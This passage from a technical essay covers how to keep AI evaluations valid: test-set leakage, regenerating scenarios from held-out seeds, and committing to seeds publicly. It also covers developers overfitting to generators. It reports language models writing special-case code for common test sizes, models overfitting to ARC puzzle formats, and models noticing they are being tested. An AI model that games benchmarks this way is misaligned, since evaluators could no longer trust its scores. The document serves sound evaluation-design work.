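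It is fairer to compare noise with the simplest alternative, dividing the scenarios into separate batches and using each batch once. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, after tightening the existing guarantees as far as they could. Even then, noise gave better guarantees only when there were many scenarios and many rounds. At 95% confidence, their formula implies that six noisy scores on 400 scenarios could each be off by nearly 50 points, while six batches of 66 scenarios would keep every score within about 20 points. For 10-point accuracy, noise becomes better than batches at very roughly 70 rounds and 30,000 scenarios.

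Better mathematics probably won't tighten the guarantee much for plain noisy scores. On 5,000 records, Rogers and colleagues found an attack whose error came within a factor of 2.5 of their guarantee. The gap was much larger for Thresholdout, which may therefore protect a test set better than anyone has proved. An evaluation team could try Thresholdout with milder settings, as Dwork and colleagues did, but would then rely on experiments instead of a guarantee.

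Batches have a drawback too. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives the typical error with batches for k questions as about √(k log k/N), slightly worse than the √(k/N) that exact scores on a reused set can reach even with simple data. But a reused set can fail much more badly. If the first reply reveals the whole set, the second agent can recognize every scenario and get a perfect score. With batches, that agent would face scenarios it had never seen.

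Rogers and colleagues also offer a method, Guess and Check, that can work with a few hundred scenarios. A team submits an estimate of its agent's true score, with a range, such as 78% plus or minus 15 points. The evaluation team confirms the estimate if the hidden-set score is close enough. Otherwise, it replies with the rounded hidden-set score, and later checks become stricter.

With 400 scenarios and 95% confidence overall, a simple version of the check would confirm that estimate in the first round if the hidden score was within about 7 points of 78%. By the sixth round, with no failures so far, the score would have to be within about 5 points. Developers with good practice scenarios should usually pass. With 40 scenarios, the range would have to be wider than 24 points either way for the evaluation team to confirm anything, even in the first round. A set that small is best used for one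 round and then retired.

### Separate sets, entry limits and retired scenarios

Reorganizing the evaluation often achieves more than choosing a cleverer form of feedback. The most useful change is to keep one test set for interim scores and another for the final result. Kaggle and ARC Prize both do this now, and *ARC Prize 2024* also recommends making both sets larger.

In the invented programme, the evaluation team could divide its 400 scenarios at random into four sets of 100, using one set for all three dry runs and a new one for each final. The margin would be about 15 points for all three finals together, the same as when reusing all 400 scenarios with a 20-bit budget, but the team could give the developers as much detail about the dry-run scenarios as it liked.

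However, each score is then based on fewer scenarios, so for an agent whose true score is 70%, the standard error rises from 2.3 points to 4.6. The interim scores also become unreliable as the programme goes on. Blum and Hardt point out that Kaggle's private set protects the final ranking but doesn't keep the public one accurate. The evaluation team therefore shouldn't publish scores from the later dry runs as results.

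Limits on entries matter because developers can pick the luckiest of several versions. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison site and released the best, according to research that Yang and Chen cite. If a team tested 27 equally good triage agents on 400 probes and reported only the highest score, luck would raise that score by about 4.6 points. Versions of one agent tend to succeed and fail on the same probes, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their scores were 0.56, a value that Yang and Chen use as an example, the gain would be about 3 points.

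Outsiders usually don't know how many versions the developers tried or how similar those versions were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many unreported versions there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing. Their method assumes that the developers didn't use benchmark scores to create the versions, so it doesn't cover tuning between rounds.

An evaluation team runs the tests, so it has the simpler option of allowing each development team one entry per round and counting every run whose result that team sees, including any rerun after a crash. It can also leave out the ranking. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 differences between neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were too small to be statistically convincing, even without hidden attempts. Ranking closely matched agents mostly encourages developers to imitate one that came first by luck.

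The evaluation team should hold back detailed feedback until it has finished using a set. After the first final, it can release all 100 scenarios with the experts' answers and each agent's results. Developers then learn exactly where their agents failed and why, which they couldn't learn from a summary score. They can also train on the released material without learning which scenarios the team drew for the next final, as long as the draws were independent and the two sets share no scenarios.

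Some evaluators never release their old tests. NIST often keeps its face-recognition data secret even after an evaluation, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They favor keeping test content private, but want evaluators to publish what a test measures and the evidence for that. They also acknowledge that secrecy stops outsiders from checking results or studying individual errors. Releasing retired scenarios solves much of this problem, but the evaluation team has to replace every set it releases. Since experts have to answer every new probe, a programme may be able to release only a few sets.

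## Generating fresh scenarios from held-out seeds

An evaluation team that has used up its leakage budget or released its old scenarios needs a new hidden set. Regeneration means producing one with a generator, a program or fixed procedure that fills in scenario templates at random. A number called the seed fixes all the random choices, so running the generator twice with the same seed gives the same scenarios. A held-out seed is one that the teams being evaluated don't know until they have frozen their agents by handing over final versions.

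Fresh scenarios counter leakage mainly because they are drawn after the agents are submitted. Suppose the five teams in the invented programme submit their agents on Monday and the evaluation team draws 400 new scenarios on Tuesday. The developers may have used every earlier score, report and scenario to shape their agents, but Tuesday's draw doesn't depend on any of that. Because the agents were fixed before the draw, ordinary sampling theory applies to the new set, and the number of revealed bits in the formula behind the leakage budget goes back to zero.

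Each new set therefore has a margin of 7 points, or about 8 if the guarantee has to hold for a team's agents in all six rounds at once. Reusing one set and reporting exact total scores gave a margin of 22 points. The lower margin holds even if the evaluation team sends out full results after every round. However, the new scenarios still come from the same generator, and developers can learn its patterns.

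### The procedure

1. Write the templates, and list the values that can fill each blank. A template might describe two casualties, with blanks for their injuries and for the minutes until evacuation, and end with a probe asking whether to treat the first one first.
2. Freeze the generator. This covers the code, the templates, the software libraries and any language model that helps write the text.
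3. Collect the frozen agents, with their model weights, prompts and settings. An agent that calls a language model over the internet isn't really frozen, because the model's provider can change it.
4. Draw the seed.
5. Generate the scenarios, shuffle them, and remove file dates and descriptive names.
6. Check that each scenario makes sense and doesn't repeat an earlier one. Replace rejects with the generator's next outputs, not with a new seed.
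7. Obtain reference answers from the experts, who must not see what the agents answered.
8. Score every agent on the same set, along with the frozen baseline, an agent that never changes between rounds.
9. Archive the seed, the generator, the text of every scenario (including rejects), the experts' answers and the agents' responses.

Freezing the generator before the agents arrive stops its writers from adjusting the templates to suit an agent they have seen. If the evaluation team has to draw the seed before then, perhaps because the experts need more time, the count for the new set still starts at zero. But the scenarios then exist while developers are still working on their agents, so the log has to cover them from the day of the draw.

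*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* describes how file timestamps spoiled a Kaggle competition on detecting alien radio signals. The organizers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and forgot to reset the timestamps, which let competitors easily predict the labels.

The validity check gives the evaluation team some discretion, so the team should write down the grounds for rejection before the draw and finish checking before any agent runs, though it will still need to make exceptions. CRIL, a French computing laboratory, reports in *Benchmarks selection* that it removed one puzzle by hand after a largely random selection for a 2025 solver competition, and it acknowledges that it probably made some mistakes. Publishing such removals lets outsiders judge whether they favored anyone.

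### Proving that nobody picked the seed

An evaluation team that holds the frozen agents could generate several sets of scenarios and keep the one on which its preferred agent scores best. If that agent's true score is 70%, its score on the best of ten 400-scenario sets would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Nobody could detect this from the chosen set, because each of the ten is an ordinary random draw.

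The usual defense is to publish a commitment. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 64-character fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint, or to recover a long random text from its fingerprint. The evaluation team picks a secret random number and publishes its fingerprint before the agents arrive. After retiring the set, the team publishes the number. Anyone can then check that the two match, and anyone with the generator can recreate the scenarios.

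A matching fingerprint proves that the evaluation team didn't change the number after seeing the agents, but not that the team chose it blindly. Before committing, the team could have tried a thousand numbers on the previous round's agents and kept the one that most helped the agent it preferred. The new version of that agent would probably benefit too.

A public random source closes this gap, because its value doesn't exist until after the deadline. SMT-COMP is an annual contest for SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. Its organizers, Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, build the seed from two ingredients:

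- Every entrant except the organizers supplies a whole number. The organizers add these up and keep the remainder after dividing by 2³⁰, about a billion.
- They then add 100 times the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index, ignoring any remaining decimals. If the index opened at 20,431.87, they would add 2,043,187.

According to SMT-COMP, the 2025 contest required final solver versions by Friday, June 27, and took the index value used in its seed from the following Monday. This kept entrants from adapting their solvers to the seed and organizers from choosing it.

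The 2026 rules take the index from a date "specified in the timeline", but the timeline contains no such date. The organizers may start the contest once the exchange opens on the day after the final deadline, so they probably mean June 11. But an organizer free to pick any of ten trading days could choose among ten seeds, which the rule is meant to prevent. An evaluation team should name the source, the day and the hour, and say what happens if the source fails.

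When the scenarios have to stay secret, it is better to derive the seed from both a public value and a secret number. An index that opens within 1% of 20,000 has only about 40,000 possible values, so if the seed came from the index alone, a developer with a copy of the generator could produce every possible set of scenarios before the deadline. To prevent this, the evaluation team commits to a secret number, waits for the public value, and hashes the two together to get the seed. The team can't steer the result because it commits before the public value is known, and developers can't predict it because they don't know the secret number.

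The secret number should be at least 128 bits long, and the generator has to use all of it. Many random-number functions accept only a seed of around 30 bits. With a seed that short, a developer who had the generator and had seen one scenario from the set could try all of the roughly one billion seeds on an ordinary computer, find the one that reproduces that scenario, and generate the other 399. SMT-COMP doesn't face this risk because its test problems are public.

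Each use of randomness also needs its own seed. In a Kaggle competition on predicting how fast AI models run, the organizers shuffled two of the five subsets of data with the same seed. As *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* recounts, teams improved their scores by applying the order of one subset to the other. The evaluation team can avoid this by adding a different label to the secret before each hash, such as "round 3, scenarios" or "public samples", which produces unrelated seeds.

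Organizers who compete in their own contest have the most reason to prove that they didn't choose the seed. ICCMA, a competition for programs that work out which arguments in a dispute can stand together, lets its organizers enter. ICCMA's *Rules* for 2025 state that no organizer or group of organizers can impose a seed, but don't explain what prevents it. Each organizer could commit to a number and reveal it only after everyone had committed, and the sum would be the seed. One honest participant is enough to make the sum unpredictable, but the last person to reveal could work out the result and then refuse, so the rules should cover refusals.

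### How many different scenarios are there?

A new seed doesn't guarantee new scenarios if the generator can produce only a few thousand. Suppose the template has ten possible injuries for each of two casualties, five possible backgrounds for the first casualty, and ten locations. That makes 10 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 5,000 scenarios. The evaluation team draws 400 of them independently in each round, with all 5,000 equally likely.

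Before round four, the generator has made 1,200 draws. The chance that a particular scenario has not yet been drawn is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,200, or about 79%. About 21% of the 400 scenarios in round four, or 85, will therefore be repeats from earlier rounds. About 16 more will duplicate another scenario in the same set.

In general, if the generator can produce S equally likely scenarios and the team draws n per round, the expected number of repeats in round t is n × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^(n(t−1))). With 400 draws per round, this gives:

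| Possible scenarios | Repeats in round 2 | Repeats in round 4 | Repeats in round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 31 | 85 | 132 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Repeats matter most if the evaluation team releases old scenarios with their answers. Suppose an agent gets 70% of unfamiliar probes right and its developers have stored all the released answers. In round four it would get the 85 repeats right and 70% of the rest, for a score of about 76%.

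The formula for the margin does not reveal this. The true score is an average over everything the generator can produce, and the agent has now memorized about a fifth of that. Its true score has therefore also risen to 76%, so the measured score is accurate but no longer shows how the agent handles unfamiliar situations. Rejecting repeats and continuing to draw fixes this, because the score then estimates the agent's average over unused scenarios, which is what the programme needs to measure. A pool of 5,000 scenarios is enough for twelve sets of 400.

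Unequal probabilities make repeats more common. If half of all draws come from the same 500 scenarios, perhaps because the writers gave common injuries more weight, about 165 of the 400 scenarios in round four will be repeats. Such weighting can be good design because it makes the test resemble real work, but it requires a larger generator.

The number of possible scenarios can be much larger than the number of different decisions they pose. Adding a blank for the minutes until evacuation, with 160 possible values, turns 5,000 scenarios into 800,000. But changing 41 minutes to 42 will hardly ever change the right decision, so a developer who has the answer to one version effectively has the answer to both. Comparing the texts character by character would miss these near-repeats, as well as copies that differ only in names or in the order of the casualties. The evaluation team should instead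 compare the values in the blanks, group those that experts would treat alike, and count how many different decisions the generator can pose.

### Which features to vary

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego explains mathematically which features help against the special cases that language models wrote in his experiments. A program can have a special case for every value if a feature draws its values from a short public list, but a handful of special cases will almost never match a value drawn from a wide range in which no value is much more likely than another.

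His worked example is a calculation used in the encryption scheme Kyber. A tester could vary the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, but only a few moduli are in common use and anyone can look them up. They include 3,329 for Kyber, 8,380,417 for Dilithium and 12,289 for Falcon. The tester could instead vary the problem size, choosing from about 100,000 values and avoiding powers of two, which programmers tend to try first.

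Suppose an agent treats at most L values as special cases, each of which can move its result by up to σ from a base level. Let μ be the probability of the likeliest value and N the number of test cases. Gallego proves that the expected gap between the measured score and the true score is at most

2σL × √(μ/N)

When the tester varies the size, the formula limits the gap to 0.9 points out of 100, given 2,048 test cases, 128 special cases and the largest possible σ (half the score range). When developers can list every value, as they can with the moduli, an attack using yes/no comparisons inflates the score by at least 1.6 points, and by about 7 in simulation.

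The proof treats the special values as fixed before the draw, so it doesn't cover developers who have read the hidden scenarios and can list the exact values in them. It also doesn't cover rules about ranges, such as treating every evacuation time under an hour alike, however many different times there are. In Gallego's simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, rules about ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as rules that named single values.

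A fresh draw protects against both kinds of attack, because each exploits the values that happen to be common in one particular set. Gallego's theorem applies to a fixed set, and he leaves changing the set between rounds to later work. The case for regeneration therefore relies on the simpler argument about independence.

Guessable features are still a problem after regeneration. If the hidden scenarios use only the ten injuries in a published manual, developers can write a rule for each one and score well on every new draw. The score would be accurate for those ten injuries but would not measure performance on any others. This is misleading only if medics will also face injuries that are not in the manual.

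For numerical features, Gallego recommends avoiding the values people naturally choose. In two physics simulations, GPT-5.5 had written fast code specifically for grids with sides of 256, 1,024 or 2,048 cells. The held-out grids had sides of 192 and 1,536 cells, so that code did not apply to them. In one simulation, the gain fell from 33% on the test grids to 1% on the held-out grids. In the other, a 9% gain became a 12% loss. A triage generator might similarly use 37 or 52 minutes more often than 30 or 60.

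Gallego's most revealing tests changed something that wasn't named in the interface, such as the statistics of the input data. In triage, the equivalent might be the mix of casualties or the order in which information arrives. These changes are more likely to alter the right decision than changing a number is, so they make better tests, but experts have to think about each one afresh.

### How competitions and test generators do it

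VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that try to prove facts about neural networks, comes close to the full procedure. One such fact might be that no tiny change to a photograph will alter how a network labels it. A benchmark is a group of related problems, such as one network and a hundred photographs. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the organizers in 2021 encouraged everyone who proposed a benchmark to supply a script that could generate new random problems for the final evaluation, and in 2022 they made randomization compulsory. In the call for the 2026 competition, the organizers still ask proposers for a way to generate problems from a seed.

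Fresh problems let the organizers give teams generous feedback. In 2022, teams could run their tools as often as necessary on the same type of hardware the contest used and watch the output live. With a reused hidden set, that much feedback would have exhausted any leakage budget within hours. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants in 2025 had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. The organizers have since published their evaluation platform, so teams can now run practice tests in their own laboratories.

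The protection applies to individual problems, not to whole benchmarks. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, and in 2022 they could in practice tune for each network as well. Competing teams can also propose benchmarks, so a team may know one of the generators thoroughly. A held-out seed still prevents that team from knowing which problems will come up, if someone else draws the seed. The 2026 call doesn't specify who draws it.

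SMT-COMP has the stronger rule for seeds but doesn't generate new problems. It selects problems from a public library and scrambles them so that solvers can't recognize them by their wording. In a category of 10,000 problems, the seed determines which 1,400 are used. If a category has 300 or fewer, the contest uses all of them, and the seed affects only the scrambling. Since 2026, the problems have come from the previous year's edition of the library, so that no entrant gets access to them before the others.

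Newer tools use language models to write the scenarios. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that tests how often an AI model shows a chosen behavior, such as flattering a user's delusions. One model analyzes a description of the behavior, and a model then generates situations that might provoke it. Another simulates the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues built four such tests and ran them on 16 models after only a few days' work.

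In Bloom, a seed is a configuration file with the description, example transcripts and choice of models. Running the same file again produces different scenarios, so an outsider can't recreate a past test from the file alone, and the evaluation team would have to archive the full text. Even so, when Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, the share of conversations showing the behavior generally varied little between sets.

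The choice of language model can change the test considerably. When different models wrote questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Another experiment compared an ordinary model with a version told to become more and more peppy. The two versions differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale when some models played the user, but by only 1 when GPT-5 did. An evaluation team that upgraded its scenario-writing model between rounds would be giving a different test, even with the same templates.

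Bloom adapts each conversation to the model under test, so no two agents face quite the same scenario. It can keep the opening text fixed, and a contest between teams should do so. It can also make 50 scenarios by writing ten and varying each one four times, but it is safer to count these as ten independent scenarios. Anthropic found that the evaluation improved when it discarded conversations that were unrealistic or in which the model seemed to realize it was being tested. In a contest, this filter would remove different scenarios for different agents, so the evaluation team should judge realism from the scenario text alone, before any agent runs.

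| Practice | What is new each time | What controls the random choices | Where the right answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP | Problems within each benchmark | A seed for each benchmark's script | The tools' own results, with proof required in disputes |
| SMT-COMP | The selection and wording of public problems | Entrants' numbers and a stock index | Known answers, or agreement between solvers |
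| ICCMA | A random draw from old and unseen problems | A seed that no group of organizers can impose | In the main track, certificates that back up certain answers |
| Bloom | Every scenario | A configuration file and the models' own randomness | A judge model |

### Paying for new answers

In the first three of these practices, computers can do most of the checking, but in triage, every new probe needs the experts' answers. If five experts each spend two minutes on each of 400 probes, one set takes about 13 hours per expert, or 67 hours in all. A fresh set for each of six rounds takes 400 hours. In the Moment allows 45 days to deliver each report, so the time is manageable if the experts are available, and the agents can run while the experts work. But the experts are senior medical staff with other duties, and the programme has to pay for or borrow their time in every round.

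*The RERS Challenge* (2021) describes a contest for software-checking tools that uses generated test programs. The way the generator builds each program determines the correct answers. A triage generator could also produce correct answers for questions that a medical protocol settles, but not for In the Moment's disputed decisions.

VNN-COMP's organizers often don't know the correct answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a property is false must produce an input that violates it, and the organizers run the network on that input to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier contests allowed for rounding errors, so two contradictory answers could in principle both have counted as correct. In 2026, the organizers tightened the check and put near misses in a separate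 class, which carries no penalty but doesn't count as proof that another tool is wrong. An evaluation team could similarly set aside probes on which its experts split three to two, as long as it sets that rule beforehand.

If the evaluation team changes only details that don't affect the decision, such as names or locations, it can reuse the old answers and save the experts' time. This can help against an agent that has memorized exact wording, but it does little against developers who understood the original scenario, because the same answer still applies.

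A language model could stand in for the experts on some probes, though the evidence is thin. Gupta and colleagues compared eleven judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, while Anthropic reports 0.23 for the weakest. The judges were rating whether a behavior was present, which is easier than predicting how a particular group of medics would choose between two casualties. If a model gave the wrong reference answer on 5% of probes, an agent's score could shift by up to 5 points. An evaluation team trying this should have experts answer a random sample of each new set, and use the model only if its answers closely match theirs.

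The experts could also answer all 2,400 probes before the programme starts, and the seed would pick 400 unused ones for each round. This takes the same 400 hours but removes the rush after each deadline. However, the whole bank has to stay secret for years, and one leaked copy could expose every remaining set.

The evaluation team could save time by reusing one set for the dry runs and regenerating only for the finals, which takes four sets and about 267 hours of expert work. If that is still too much, the team could generate smaller sets for the finals. With 200 scenarios in each final set and 400 in the dry-run set, the experts' work falls to about 167 hours, but the margin for a single final rises from 7 points to about 10.

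## What a new seed does not hide

A new seed produces new scenarios from the same generator, so the templates, the number ranges, the pattern of the experts' answers and the list of situations that never come up all stay the same. Developers can learn these over several rounds and still use them after the evaluation team regenerates the set.

Suppose the generator in the invented programme has twelve triage templates, each ending in a yes/no probe about whether to treat the first casualty before the second. In one template, the first casualty is bleeding heavily from the thigh and the second has a broken wrist. In another, the second casualty caused the explosion that hurt them both, and the target human gives weight to moral desert. The generator varies the names, ages, locations and minutes until evacuation, but these details seldom change the experts' decision. Each template therefore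 has a favored answer, which is right in 90% of its draws.

After the first final, the evaluation team releases the 400 retired scenarios with the experts' answers. That gives developers about 33 examples of each template, and the favored answer is right in about 30 of them. A developer can sort the examples in an afternoon and put one from each template into the agent's prompt, so that the agent only has to recognize the template.

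| Agent | New draw from the same twelve templates | Scenarios from unfamiliar templates |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the template and gives its favored answer | 90% | 50% |
| Weighs the injuries and the target human's values | 90% | 90% |
| Gets 70% right by skill, and has learned six of the templates | 80% | 70% |

The first two agents get the same score on every new seed. The margin of 7 points for a fresh set still holds for both, because the first agent does get 90% of the generator's scenarios right. But the programme manager wants to know how well the agents triage, and these scores cover only the generator's twelve templates.

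Teams that see only total scores learn more slowly. Reversing an agent's answer on one template changes its score by about 7 points, roughly twice the chance variation between two fresh sets. A team could therefore work out the correct answer for perhaps one template per round.

Recording all the favored answers takes only 12 bits, compared with 400 for the answers to one full set. After regeneration, the count of bits revealed about the new set correctly starts at zero, but those 12 bits remain useful until the evaluation team retires the templates. The team should therefore keep a separate record of what it has revealed about the generator, and not reset that record with each new seed.

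### Skill and habit

The programme intends developers to learn some things from the generated scenarios. If they discover in a dry run that their agent underrates heavy bleeding, and they fix that, the agent gets better at triage. But they may also learn the writers' habits, such as nearly always making the right casualty the one whose occupation is mentioned, or patterns in the scoring, such as the experts hardly ever choosing to wait. A useful test is whether the lesson would help with a scenario written by someone who had never seen the generator.

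Some lessons are hard to classify as harmful or harmless. If evacuation always arrives within an hour in the generated scenarios, developers may build an agent that never plans for a longer wait. This does no harm if medics in the field never wait longer, but nobody can tell from this generator's scores whether they do.

CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how completely two kinds of learning can overlap. A character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, a program builds each level from a seed, so researchers have an almost unlimited supply of levels. The levels vary widely in difficulty, but the coin is always at the far right.

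In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels by trial and error, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. On ordinary levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that just goes right earn the same score, so testing on new seeds could not have distinguished them, however many were used. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it 55.50% of the time, because it often ran into the coin by accident.

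### Games with generated levels

Testing on new levels catches agents that have memorized old ones. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends training agents on 500 levels of a game and testing them on unseen levels from the same generator. In most of its games, agents did much worse on the unseen levels. But this test can't detect a habit that raises an agent's score on every level the generator makes.

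To look for such habits, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, also tested agents on human-designed levels. They wrote generators for four games, each able to produce about 10⁸ to 10²⁴ different levels, depending on the difficulty. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, their best agents won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five human-designed levels.

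One of those five begins with a river on the starting row, which the Frogs generator never produces. Justesen and colleagues couldn't fully explain the other failures. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, agents did about as well on the human-designed levels as on the generated ones. So agents can learn a general skill from generated levels, but the number of levels a generator can produce doesn't indicate whether they will.

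These were small networks that learned from pixels. A language model brings much more general knowledge to a new task, but it can still pick up narrow habits in training. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents in one environment and tested them in others. Training in any one of three environments consistently improved agents' scores in other environments too, though by less than in the one they trained in. After training on BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world, models with 7 billion parameters lost an average of 3.23 points in other environments. On WebShop, a simulated online store, their score fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

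Researchers still use the 2019 games and disagree about how to interpret the results. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) describes an agent that scored 5.1 times as much as random play on new levels when it sampled its actions, but less than random play when it always took its top choice. The paper recommends reporting the random-play score alongside every result. For a triage test, it would be more useful to compare against an agent that knows only which template it is facing.

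### New numbers and new structure

Researchers also regenerate test questions for language models from templates. The best-known case, GSM-Symbolic, turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates and produced 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. It tested 25 models, found a consistent decline in scores from the original problems, and took this as a sign that the models couldn't really reason.

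Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, accounting for the fact that versions of the same problem are not independent. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in about half of those 8. The models all had fewer than 30 billion parameters and none was recent, so the result may not hold for today's best models. If changing the numbers hardly affects most models, it is a weak test of whether they have learned a method that fits only the template.

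Changing the structure of a problem has a larger effect. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve PhD students edit 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One edit kept the solution method and usually changed only the numbers. The other was also small, but the original method no longer worked.

| Model | Original problems | Same method | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
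| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Part of the drop in the last column is ordinary difficulty, because the students deliberately made those problems harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and judged that about 40% came from applying the original problem's method or assuming its conditions. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen from a round table of ten were sitting together, which is 1/12. The edited version chooses them in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. All these models are now old, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current ones.

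A random draw can also miss the hard cases within a template. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched math, finance and engineering templates for the names and numbers on which a model performed worst. Performance fell up to five times as much as it did with random draws. Evaluators could use such a search to find weak spots, but not to rank teams, because the search picks different scenarios for each model and the result is no longer an average over the population.

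Unguessable values don't solve the problem either. In the bucket-sorting task in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, two models' programs lost nearly all their speed gains on data in which a few values dominated, because they relied on the values being evenly spread. Gallego notes that drawing values from a wide range doesn't prevent this, because the programs don't refer to any particular value. A new seed doesn't prevent it either, since the new values follow the same distribution. In triage, if the sicker casualty came second in 80% of scenarios, an agent that favored the second casualty would have an advantage whatever the names and injuries.

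### How many templates are enough?

To make a claim about triage in general, the evaluation team has to count templates instead of scenarios. If the twelve templates were a random sample from a large pool, the safe value of N in the formula for the margin would be 12. The margin would then be 39 points before any feedback, and 71 points for a team that had received 12 bits of feedback. A 10-point margin would require 185 templates, even with no feedback. Few programmes could write that many, and real templates are not a random sample, so the evaluation team will usually have to choose templates by judgement.

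Allowing for shared templates can change a conclusion. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had a small language model train itself over three rounds to predict what short computer programs print. The exam had 889 programs from 25 templates. The third round produced a significant gain in all four runs of the experiment when Schröder counted every program separately, but the gain was clear in only one run when he allowed for the shared templates.

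He then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs from 78 templates. On this exam the third round did add 2.9 points on average, but the first round, which had seemed to help most, added almost nothing. The original exam had exaggerated the early gain because it contained only programs that the untrained model had failed.

### New puzzles in a familiar format

In the recent case of the ARC benchmark, the test puzzles stayed secret but their format became familiar. Each hidden puzzle had its own rule, written by a person, so memorizing old puzzles shouldn't have helped. But *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that models were overfitting to the first two versions because the public and private puzzles were too much alike.

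The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC shows people colored grids, but the model received grids of whole numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, but much weaker evidence about the effect on scores. The organizers acknowledge they can't measure how much the familiarity helped or tell whether any developer intended it. They also believe reasoning models had made real progress.

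*ARC-AGI-3* explains how developers could exploit the similarity without seeing any hidden puzzles. They would ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of practice puzzles, enough to cover most of what the hidden set might contain.

A triage programme is partly protected from this method because no software can check a disputed decision. Developers can generate as many practice scenarios as they like, but they have to guess the experts' answers or learn them from released sets.

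ARC Prize responded by making the private environments of the third version deliberately unlike the public ones. The public set has 25 games and serves only as a demonstration, while two private sets have 55 each. Early tests suggested this difference was necessary. Researchers built supporting software for language models around three public games, then tried it on others they hadn't seen. With one package, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

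By July 2026, coding agents were scoring close to the maximum on the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports these results and interprets them as saturation of the public set only. Two of the models were released after the games became public and may have been trained on them, and the study did not include the private sets.

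ARC Prize also tries to exclude systems built specifically for its games from its official ranking, because it wants to measure general intelligence. A triage programme shouldn't copy that rule, because it pays developers to specialize in triage and only needs to discourage them from specializing in one generator.

### What the evaluation team can change

The evaluation team can check for favored answers before the first round, using only the experts' answers to a trial set. For each template, it takes the most common answer and counts how often that answer is right. If the average across templates is 90%, an agent that knows only the templates will score about 90%. The check takes very little work, but it finds only patterns tied to a whole template and misses subtler ones, such as those in the order of the casualties.

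Structural changes can lower that figure, though they have to be plausible. The writers could add a third casualty, provide too few tourniquets, or reveal halfway through that the quiet patient has stopped breathing. If such changes made the favored answer right only 60% of the time, the template-only agent would score about 60%.

It is hard to know in advance how much variation is enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. But in a maze game, agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on its location until it could appear across quite a large area.

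Holding back whole template families is a stronger measure. A family is a group of templates that the same rule would solve. The evaluation team in the invented programme could write 24 families, use 12 for the dry runs, and introduce four new ones in each of the three finals. The team can use a held-out seed to assign families to rounds, so nobody has to choose. An agent that relies on favored answers would then get no help from the dry runs.

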